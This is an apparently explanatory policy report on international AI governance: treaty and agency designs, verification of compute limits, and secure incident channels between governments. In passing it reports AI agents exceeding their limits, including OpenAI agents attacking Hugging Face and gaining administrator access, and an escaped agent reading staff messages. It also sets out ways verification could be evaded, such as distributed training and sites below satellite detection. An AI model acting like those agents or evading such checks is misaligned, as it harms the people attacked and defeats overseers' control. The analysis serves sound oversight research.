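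The UN scientific panel now does much of what "International Institutions for Advanced AI" proposed for its Commission on Frontier AI. The objections it raises to the other two bodies, the Frontier AI Collaborative and the AI Safety Project, still apply. The Collaborative would struggle to share its best systems widely, because a model that helps a hospital can also help an attacker. The Safety Project might not get enough access to companies' models, and it could draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they are most needed.

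Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would promote research and wider access to AI, develop safeguards, and monitor whether states comply with them. He would build it up from existing arrangements. The safety institutes would start by testing frontier models and strengthening their network, and governments would then agree on safeguards at the AI summits. After that, the agency would monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. States that failed to comply would lose access to advanced chips under the agreement described in the previous section. The institutes have tested models and strengthened their network, but the summits have not produced binding safeguards.

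*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would give the institutes themselves much more power. Any model above a compute threshold would undergo audits of its abilities and of its developer's information security and risk management. A network of institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The treaty is "conditional" because it would not stop development in advance.

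The earlier proposals they review set very different thresholds. Miotti and Wasil wanted regulation to start at 10²¹ operations, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵, ten thousand times higher. Scholefield and colleagues also report that Britain's institute does not think today's tests can certify a model as safe. The power to pause therefore depends heavily on whether danger or safety has to be proved, and by whom. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers of a danger, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil want the developer to provide positive evidence of safety. When the tests are inconclusive, development would continue under Righetti's approach and stop under Miotti and Wasil's.

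### The MIRI agreement

The most restrictive design is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without either. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

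Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their maximum speed, they would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to perform 10²². The limit would therefore make a forbidden run very slow on unmonitored chips, but would do little to prevent a smaller unapproved run.

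Scher and colleagues would also forbid some research, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. A cap on compute alone would therefore lose most of its effect within a few years. Members would check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

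An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. If a country kept working towards superintelligence, members would first use diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then act to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, which could presumably include sabotage or force. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving the problems that now make advanced AI hard to control.

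The drafters admit that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak sensitive information and that a government could abuse its powers to track chips and researchers. They reply that superintelligence in the hands of one company would concentrate power far more, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify accepting these drawbacks. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand could accept every technical part of the plan and still think its drawbacks far outweigh its benefits.

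| Design | Trigger | Powers | Members | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) | None fixed | Set standards, help states apply them, possibly monitor compliance | States, perhaps with companies and others | Left open |
| International AI Agency (Belfield) | The largest training runs, about 10²⁶ operations in 2024 | Promote access, develop safeguards, monitor states and later inspect data centres | Grows out of the institutes' network and the AI summits | Loss of access to advanced chips |
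| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | A compute threshold | Audit models, security and company governance | States, working through a network of safety institutes | Pause in development |
| MIRI agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Approval from 10²² operations, ban above 10²⁴ | Monitor chips, restrict research | United States and China first, then as many states as possible | From diplomatic pressure to disrupting the project |

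### Altman's three paths

In October 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals for developing AI safely that the industry had discussed, The Information reported in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The first, which Altman favours, is an international agency like the IAEA, according to 龙's Chinese account of the report, *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*. In May 2023 he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had already argued that superintelligence might need such an agency, with powers to inspect systems, require audits and track the use of compute and energy.

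Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) reports that the agency Altman described in his October talk would audit the most powerful systems before release and control how much computing capacity the world uses. The IAEA keeps its safety work separate from its safeguards. The audits are safety work and the limit on compute is closer to safeguards, but Altman's agency would apparently have compulsory powers over both.

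Altman called the second path the "Demis plan", after Hassabis. About ten years ago, Hassabis suggested an institution like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, that would merge the main AI companies or pool their output and supply new models to participating countries. Infobae describes the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI as a smaller version of this idea. That is misleading, because a body that sets common rules leaves the companies competing with each other.

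On the third path, one developer reaches the point where its AI can improve itself, pulls ahead economically and deprives everyone else of computing power (The News International, *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, 2026). Altman called this path terrible and said he had included it only for completeness. He named it the "Eliezer plan" after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once used burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI, as an example of a drastic act that might prevent a catastrophe. The name is an unfair summary of what Yudkowsky wants. He has publicly called for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development, and the MIRI agreement is much closer to that position.

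OpenAI expects to decide within a year which path to promote. Altman conceded that the first two need large-scale coordination among companies or governments, and that OpenAI can't let its competitors gain on it in the meantime. His preference also suits his company, since OpenAI would remain a separate business under an agency but perhaps not under a merger.

### What a joint laboratory would change

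While laboratories are separate, each government has to find out what its rivals are training, and the rivals have reasons to hide it. In a joint laboratory, engineers from all member states could work on the same model and read the same logs. The members would decide together when to start the next training run. No company could gain an advantage by skipping a test, because there would be no competitors.

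This only works if nobody builds a similar laboratory elsewhere, so several proposals reserve the largest training runs for the joint one. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Tolga Bilge for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which alone could train above 10²³ operations but could not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil would give a Multinational AGI Consortium sole permission to train above 10²⁴. Under either plan, members would still need inspections to look for secret training runs outside the laboratory.

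States have considered shared control of a dangerous technology before. In 1946 American officials and scientists concluded that inspections alone could not stop countries from secretly making atomic bombs, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage uranium mines and the most dangerous nuclear plants. The United States put a version of the plan to the UN, but the Soviet Union rejected it and tested its own bomb in 1949. The later IAEA is more modest. It relies on inspections and owns no national programme.

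CERN is a more encouraging example of joint research, but its physicists publish their results, which have little immediate commercial or military value. Members of a joint AI laboratory would be sharing technology that could earn billions of dollars and help them fight a war. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, shows that the United States, China and Russia can belong to the same scientific project, but also that such projects can be slow. The partners signed the agreement in 2006 and, in 2024, postponed the start of research to 2034.

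Belfield proposes a politically less ambitious partnership between companies, the United States and its allies. It would start with a pilot project, expand if that succeeded and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. He argues that the partnership would be safer and more legitimate than projects run by one company or one state. Cost may also push companies towards it. Belfield estimated in 2024 that by 2030 the largest training run might need 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. But a partnership without China gives China a reason to build a rival, and the race would continue with fewer competitors.

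Putting everything in one laboratory has some security advantages. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance per year of having their model weights stolen, independently of one another. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single laboratory with equally good security would face a 10% risk. But every spy agency excluded from the project would concentrate on that one target, and staff from many countries would have access to it.

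The greater danger is the concentration of power. Whoever controlled the laboratory would decide who could use the strongest models. A mistake in its safety methods would affect every model it produced, and there would be no independent laboratory to notice. The country hosting it might also take control in a crisis. Accascina recounts that earlier in 2026 the White House suspended access to Anthropic's most capable model, then two weeks later allowed roughly a hundred American institutions to use it. Foreign members of a joint laboratory in the United States would want strong guarantees against similar treatment. If those guarantees failed, the result would look much like the third path that Altman opposes, with a government in charge.

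A joint project limited to safety research, like the one Ho and colleagues sketched, would avoid most of these problems. Companies could take part without merging, and governments would not have to give up their own AI programmes. But because they could all keep developing AI separately, the project would do nothing to stop the race.

### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Critics argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that make it much harder to control. An essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs: Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ* summarises in Russian, adds that supporters of the comparison overrate the nuclear regime, whose success remains in dispute. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They credit the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states, but note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without joining the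 treaty and that North Korea did so after leaving it. The NPT has survived these four failures, but they think a single superintelligence built outside the agreement they drafted could be as dangerous as a nuclear war.

**Scarce material.** A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh and account for. Belfield and other defenders of the comparison answer that frontier AI needs advanced chips, whose supply chain is even more concentrated, and huge data centres that are hard to hide. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also argues that limits on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified and independently audited. This is a good answer for the largest training runs today. But the same chip can serve customers or train a forbidden model, and an inspector can't tell which from its location.

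The amount of compute needed also falls, by a factor of three each year according to Scher and colleagues' estimate. If the plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen as quickly, the inspectors' 8 kilograms would have become 33 grams after five years. An agency could keep lowering its threshold to match, but it would have to monitor many more computers each time. Banning research on algorithms would avoid this, but it would mean policing ideas as well as machines.

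Unlike stolen uranium, a stolen model's weights can be copied any number of times, and no agency can recall them from the internet. Defenders of the nuclear comparison can reply that the knowledge needed to build a bomb has spread too, and that nuclear controls work because this knowledge is useless without material. For AI, the equivalent material is chips, and running a large model for millions of users takes a lot of them. But running it for one criminal takes far fewer, so the reply is weak for any model that is dangerous on a small scale. An agency would therefore have to act before training finished, as Scher and colleagues also conclude.

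**Civilian value.** Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's electricity, while companies are applying AI in almost every industry. Regroup Playbook therefore prefers aviation as a model. Governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the beginning, but AI, like flying, is already part of daily life. Aviation's rules have allowed the industry to grow to 5 billion passengers a year.

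This is the strongest argument against copying the IAEA's restrictions, but it also supports copying its offer of help in exchange for oversight. States accepted nuclear inspections partly because they wanted help with peaceful uses, and Belfield's proposed agency would likewise combine oversight with help. A developer can let foreign hospitals use a model over the internet without giving them its weights, much as the fuel bank supplies reactor fuel without giving a country the means to enrich uranium. A high threshold would also exempt most AI products. But customers often most want the newest models, which are the ones an agency would hold back.

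Most frontier models belong to companies whose investors expect them to move quickly, whereas states built nuclear weapons and still control them. But international inspectors already visit private property. The IAEA checks privately owned reactors, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has carried out thousands of inspections at industrial sites. Accascina points out that AI companies let government institutes test their models because the tests give them a credential they can show to others.

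State ownership could be the greater obstacle. The IAEA has no right to inspect the weapons of the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, and those powers accept safeguards on their civilian sites only voluntarily. If the US or Chinese government took over its country's leading AI laboratories for military purposes, an agency closely modelled on the IAEA would have no right to inspect them.

**Speed.** President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953. It opened four years later, and its additional protocol followed in 1997. A frontier model can be out of date within months. In IPS Journal, a former OECD chief of staff counters that governments can move fast when they want to, citing the International Energy Agency, which followed the oil shock of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, set up in 1989. Both began among rich countries that largely shared an interest in the problem.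 A group of allies could probably found an AI agency just as quickly, but they would then have to persuade China, and possibly the United States, to join.

American law would also delay a treaty, because the Senate would have to ratify it by a two-thirds majority. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk and have interviewed arms control negotiators, told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the need for Senate ratification makes a treaty a "non-starter". But a president can use other forms of agreement. Nixon's 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles needed only simple majorities in both houses of Congress.

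The Harrises' other objection, that no one can yet verify with confidence that China has stopped, is harder to answer. They expect Trump and Xi to negotiate directly only after an AI incident has killed people, perhaps by cutting off power to millions for a month. Political leaders would then want an agreement within weeks. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft partly so that negotiators would have a text to start from in such a situation.

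## How could compliance be checked?

If the United States and China agreed to pause large training runs, each would want evidence that the other had stopped. How easily it could get that evidence depends on what the agreement covers, because some activities leave far more traces than others.

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for months and uses as much electricity as a town, so outsiders can detect it. A required safety test may need only a few machines for a week, and the main evidence that it took place is the developer's own logs. Inspectors can check a model's safeguards by querying it, but testing the public version reveals nothing about the version the company's staff use. The protection of model weights is harder still to check, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Inspectors therefore have to judge the defences, for example by reading access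 records or hiring experts to attempt a break-in.

Arms control inspectors often had something physical to measure. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which had the same first stage. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by their neutron signatures. A model's weights and code have no such signature to show how the model will behave. But chips take up space, draw power and come from a few factories, so most proposals would check compliance by accounting for chips and the work they do.

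The most detailed plan comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper based on published research and 18 interviews with experts. They divide the problem into four questions:

1. Did the developer really do the work it declared?
2. Did that work meet the rules, for example by passing a required test?
3. Did the known data centres also do large-scale work that nobody declared?
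4. Are there large data centres that nobody declared?

A state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever of the four questions inspectors were worst at answering, so good answers to the other three would not make up for a weak one. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of checks: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Each layer, if fully built, could answer all four questions by itself, and the others would be backups. When they wrote, much of the technology still had to be invented or tested, and the prototypes of 2026 have filled only some of the gaps.

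### How visible is a large training run?

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would be ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, it completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so finishing the run in that time takes about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they draw about 40 megawatts.

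That is small compared with the largest sites. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 first among operational AI data centres in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. The run would use about 4% of that capacity. If training could be spread perfectly over the whole site, the run would take less than five days.

A separate 40-megawatt building would still be easy to find. Satellites reliably detect AI data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The example run is four times that threshold, but that margin may not last. The table assumes the same type of chip throughout and uses Scher and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year.

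| Case | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| The example run today | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| The same ability a year later | 9,600 | 13.5 MW |
| The same ability two years later | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| Today's run, spread over ten sites | 2,900 at each | 4 MW at each |

Better algorithms would take the run below the satellite detection limit within two years. Governments could lower the legal threshold to keep up, but that wouldn't make small buildings easier to spot from space. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil want states to review the threshold at least once a year, and that other researchers suggest every couple of months.

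Distributed training, in which several smaller sites work on one model, has the same effect without any improvement in algorithms. It is usually somewhat less efficient, and more sites mean more staff and contractors who know about the project. Baker and colleagues therefore expect whistleblowers and chip records to lose less of their effectiveness than site inspections as training spreads out.

From outside, compute-heavy training after pretraining can look much like serving customers, because much of the compute is used to generate answers to practice problems. A threshold for pretraining alone would miss this work, while one that counted all later compute would include ordinary business. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the MIRI agreement sets a numerical limit on training after pretraining, at 10²³ operations.

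### Satellites and electricity records

Satellites can watch a country without its permission, but they reveal little beyond a building's location and size. The main clue that a building is an AI data centre is its cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt AI data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. At one megawatt, the cooling looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open study, in which a computer program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government might disguise a building, so Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

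Electricity records can help inspectors decide where to look, if the utility company shares them. They can't prove that a site is an AI data centre, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load day and night. The United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines.

Researchers already use these methods. Epoch AI combined satellite images with building permits and company documents to locate sites holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. Neither images nor electricity bills show what the chips are computing, so they help mainly with the fourth question, whether any data centres went undeclared.

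### Chip registers

Belfield's proposed register of advanced chips could be fairly complete for new chips, because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Random audits could check chips at any point from manufacture until their owners scrap them.

Inspectors can check a small sample of chips. Suppose a country has registered a million chips, and 29,000 of them, enough for the example run, are not at their registered locations. Inspectors who looked for 100 chips chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one was missing, provided that nobody could fake a chip's identity.

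Chips sold before the register started are the weak point. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is enough for more than 30 of the example runs, though the chips are unlikely to be in one place or have one owner.

No international register exists. In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of exported advanced chips. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a House committee has passed it and that the Senate's annual defence bill contains a companion version. November's US chip rule adds information about who rents chips abroad. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*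 reports that data centre operators have to check who owns and controls their customers.

A register exposes less than most other methods. An enemy could use it to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Some critics fear that "Plan A", a proposed US–China deal under which chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, would lead to surveillance of ordinary people. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that American law already treats makers and sellers of drugs such as Xanax similarly. The reply is convincing for registers and inspections, which affect companies with warehouses full of chips. It is less convincing for another part of Plan A, software that would eventually let either government halt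 the chips' work at any time.

### Inspectors and resident evaluators

Only someone with access to a data centre or its records can find out what the chips have been doing. Visiting inspectors can compare serial numbers with the register and check seals and cameras. They can also have random segments of a declared training run repeated on chips they trust and see whether the results match. Belfield describes a less intrusive method, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with undeclared work, and the auditor learns nothing about the work itself.

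Inspectors can miss work done between visits, and they can't inspect a site they don't know about. A spot check of training gives little evidence of whether the developer ran a required safety test properly. No agreement gives one state's inspectors access to another's AI data centres. The European Commission's powers over models sold in the EU don't extend to a rival government's facilities.

A resident evaluator works inside a company for months at a time. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI, as ANI reported. Residents could watch tests as they run, see which safeguards apply to internal models and talk to the engineers who maintain them. A resident could have been at OpenAI for the alert in June, whereas METR's investigators reached the company only after the Hugging Face breach.

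The White House accord also provides for outside auditors to assess whether a company's controls and monitoring work. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord doesn't specify what they must test or who they will be. At a meeting on 3 December, the six companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to the White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The first auditors may therefore start work before there is an agreed standard to audit against.

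Resident inspectors see more of a company's secrets than other inspectors do, and they may come to depend on its goodwill. Who trusts their findings also depends on who appoints and pays them. An auditor hired by OpenAI might satisfy an American regulator, but the Chinese government would have little reason to trust that auditor. It would prefer to send its own people, and OpenAI would have strong reasons to keep them out.

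### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might reveal a secret training run or a faked test result. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. A formal programme would let employees see some of what their company had declared and meet inspectors regularly in person, so a meeting would not mark anyone as an informant. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions in their answers. Both methods could start quickly because they need no new technology, and limiting the questions to agreed subjects would protect most trade secrets.

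Nobody knows how reliably whistleblowers would expose violations. A government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, and that becomes easier as AI takes over more of the engineering. Whistleblowers also need protection from their own government, which is easier to promise in an agreement than to provide. The Paris Call's promise of confidential channels does not cover the American or Chinese government.

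Intelligence agencies already exist and don't need the other side's consent. The IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But an agency can rarely show how it knows something, so other countries have to take its word. Once it is inside a laboratory's network, it also has no reason to look only for evidence about compliance. Of all these methods, intelligence gives the host the least control over what is exposed.

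### Devices on the network and inside the chips

Technical devices could monitor a data centre continuously without a foreign official in the building. Network taps would record a sample of the data passing between chips, which inspectors could compare with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture this traffic in a way both sides could trust. The design is schematic and does not address undeclared data centres. Sensors on the power supply would be simpler. Inspectors would investigate if the chips used noticeably more electricity than the declared work required.

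Engineers could add taps or sensors to existing data centres, but the results would be imprecise. If sensors measured the work at a site the size of Colossus 2 to within 5%, the margin of error would be about 47 megawatts, slightly more than the whole example run would use. The strongest taps would reach every link between chips, but manufacturers would have to redesign some hardware to make room for them.

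Features built into the chips could give the clearest view. Secure boot, for example, ensures that a chip starts only with approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a record of which model it ran, on which data, without revealing either. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's versions of these features would withstand a determined state. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions. Owners can't repair many hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

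Chips could also be designed to run only work that inspectors had approved. This would enforce the rules as well as verify compliance, but whoever controlled the approvals could shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses such a power. China is already suspicious of controls built into chips. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) reports that China rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely.

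Several groups have built parts of such a system. Free Times describes software from the start-up Lucid Computing that runs in a protected area of an AI chip and gives a yes-or-no answer about whether the chip is training a model or running a particular one. Amodo Design, another company, reruns parts of a data centre's work to confirm that the centre is running an approved model and not training a new one. Both methods need the host's cooperation and cannot find hidden sites.

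Anthropic released the best-documented prototype, FlashProve, in November. A company first publishes a mathematical fingerprint of its model. It can then prove that a particular reply came from that model, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. An evaluator could use this to confirm that customers are getting the model it tested. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that such proofs could help in "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements".

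Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes and that an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Producing the proof takes 72 to 94 times the chip time of running the model normally. Proving every reply would be impractical, but proving one in a thousand, chosen at random afterwards, would add only about 7 to 9% to the total chip time.

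The prototype works on a version of a Meta model that calculates with whole numbers, unlike most commercial systems. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared this version with 192 replies generated in the usual way, and none matched its preferred token at every position. Companies might therefore have to change how they run their models to use the prototype. A valid proof also identifies the model but does not show that it is safe or what other chips in the building are doing.

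### How can a host show enough without giving away its secrets?

Verifying a training run may give inspectors enough information to copy it. The logs needed to prove how a developer trained a model also contain the methods that make it better than its rivals. To confirm that a model is the one a company declared, an inspector might want the weights, which would let anyone who obtained them use the model. If the inspection system is poorly secured, it could spread the abilities that the agreement was meant to contain.

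Nuclear negotiators faced a similar conflict. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union, which feared spying, offered three. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August banned all tests except underground ones, which were the tests that called for inspections. AI negotiators could likewise begin with rules they can check from outside, such as limits on large new data centres, but safety tests and safeguards would then go unchecked.

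Chemical weapons inspectors use an older compromise called managed access. The host may cover sensitive equipment or switch off a screen, but it has to offer another way of answering the inspector's question. In an AI laboratory, the company's staff might type the inspector's queries into the model while the inspector watches the replies, or show the part of a log that records a test and cover the part that describes the training method. The inspector would have to decide whether the covered part could hide a violation.

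Trusted shared hardware would leave less of this judgement to people. In the design Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply and operate a small group of computers in a locked inner room. The host controls the space around it, blocks radio signals and checks everyone who leaves. The computers run the agreed tests on the developer's weights and logs, and output only a short result. The inspectors can trust the result because the computers are theirs, and the host can see that almost nothing has left the room.

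Limiting how much data can leave protects weights very well. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the host allows one megabyte out a day, copying the model would take a million days, or more than 2,700 years. A training method is harder to protect because someone can memorise it and describe it in a paragraph. Automated tests that return only "pass" or "fail" reduce this risk, but they can't follow up on something odd. No test written in advance would have shown why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which METR's investigators worked out by examining the agents' behaviour and reasoning.

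Confidential computing, a security feature in some chips, is meant to offer similar protection without a special room. Each side encrypts its data, and the chip releases the data only to a program that both sides have examined. The UK's institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot involved a willing company and a friendly government, so it provides little evidence of how well the technology would protect a model from a rival state trying to steal it.

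Until such tools are ready, the easiest thing to verify is that a data centre is switched off, because inspecting idle chips reveals little confidential information. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let data centres reopen for permitted work. Shutting them down would cut off the hospitals and businesses that use existing models, so governments are unlikely to accept it except in an emergency. That is a good reason to fund the tools now. Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the United States to do so in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, although they are not sure that the benefits of slowing AI development would outweigh the drawbacks.

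## What would a secure channel between governments consist of?

Reliable tools for checking a rival's AI work may be years away, but two governments could use equipment they already have to warn each other of incidents. The equipment is the easier part. Before an official can send a warning, someone at an AI company has to notice a problem and report it, and someone in government has to realise that it concerns another country.

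### From the developer to the foreign government

A warning has to go through three steps. The developer tells its own government, a national contact point assesses the report, and the contact point notifies its counterpart abroad. The slowest step limits how quickly the warning can arrive. Suppose the law gives a developer 72 hours to report, the contact point needs two hours, and a secure message takes ten minutes. The warning could arrive more than three days after the developer discovered the incident, and doubling the speed of the secure line would save only five minutes. California's general limit of 15 days would allow a far longer delay.

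The developer's report is probably the weakest link today, and Chatham House urges companies to expand their emergency lines to governments. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh accept that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries. They would set up the channel anyway, because mature reporting systems could take too long to develop.

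The contact point has to be staffed whenever a report might arrive. The World Health Organization (WHO) already requires this under its International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting disease outbreaks, which have each country name a "focal point" that WHO can reach at any hour. According to WHO's *National IHR Focal Points*, the office also needs staff, money, and authority or access to it. An AI contact point could meet such a rule and still be slow if its duty officer had to find three ministers before sending anything, so it would help to settle in advance which notices the officer can send alone. Britain has a written protocol for its health focal point, the UK Health Security Agency's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*. It covers contact between official bodies, but not dealings with the media or the handling of outbreaks,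 which are left to others.

The government that receives a warning has to pass it to people who can act on it, such as the engineers who run a port's computers. A warning that reaches a foreign ministry within minutes is no use if it then waits there until Monday.

### What makes a line secure

Encryption provides only part of what the line between the two contact points needs.

| Property | Failure it prevents | How to provide it |
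|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Criminals learn of a flaw before anyone has repaired it | Encrypt messages with keys that the two sides exchanged in person |
| Authentication | An impostor reports a false attack or gives a false all-clear | Require a password, a physical security key and a second officer's approval |
| Integrity | Someone changes "not contained" to "contained" on the way | Attach a code, computed from the message and a secret key, that no longer matches if anything changes |
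| Availability | The cyber-attack that prompts the warning also cuts the line | Keep several independent routes and test them daily |
| A record both sides accept | The governments later disagree about who told whom, and when | Number written messages, return receipts and sign each message digitally |

The record needs a digital signature because, if both governments hold the same secret key, either could write a message and claim that the other had sent it. With a digital signature, only the sender holds the signing key, but the recipient can check the signature.

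AI makes several of these failures more likely. The Disaster Recovery Journal's *Cyber Resilience in Emergency Communications* describes cloned voices in fake distress calls that waste emergency services' time. It covers local emergency lines, but the risk also applies to heads of government, who are easier to imitate than most people because so many recordings of them exist. An officer should therefore not accept a familiar voice as proof of identity. The recipient can instead read out a random number, which the caller's device combines with a secret key to produce a reply. An impostor without the key can't produce the right reply.

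That check fails if the attacker has taken over the caller's device. An agent with the kind of administrator access that OpenAI's agents gained in July could read a ministry's warnings or send false ones from the ministry's account. The terminal should therefore be separate from the office network. Developers' emergency line to the government needs the same separation, because an escaped agent that controls their network may be able to read what staff write about it there.

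Intent is also harder to judge. When an AI agent breaks into a foreign power station, a government may have ordered the attack, a company may have lost control of a test, criminals may be running a stolen model, or a third country may have staged the intrusion to start a quarrel. The accused government may know no more than the victim. If governments could share only confirmed facts over the channel, they would have nothing to send during the hours when a misunderstanding is most dangerous.

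### The Washington–Moscow hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when ordinary diplomatic messages proved too slow. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, recounts that the Soviet embassy in Washington sent telegrams by handing them to a Western Union messenger, and the ambassador could only hope that the messenger would not stop on the way.

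The hotline carried text, although popular culture remembers a red telephone. The two governments gave no reason for this in their *Memorandum of Understanding* of June 1963, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. The usual explanation is that an interpreter can easily mishear or soften a spoken sentence, and a leader can answer too quickly. Text also left both capitals with the same record. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each side chose its own words and the recipient's translators worked from the original. Each government supplied the other with four sets of teleprinters that used the supplier's alphabet.

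The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, according to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, and operators could switch to a radio circuit if it failed.

For encryption, the two sides used one-time tape, a roll of paper tape punched with random characters. Each character consisted of five positions, with or without a hole, which can be written as five ones and zeros. The machine compared the message with the tape and produced a 1 wherever they differed:

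message 11000, key 10110 → transmitted 01110

The recipient combined 01110 with an identical key tape and got 11000 back. Depending on the key, the intercepted 01110 could stand for any of the 32 possible characters. An eavesdropper therefore learned nothing, provided that the keys were truly random and nobody used a tape twice.

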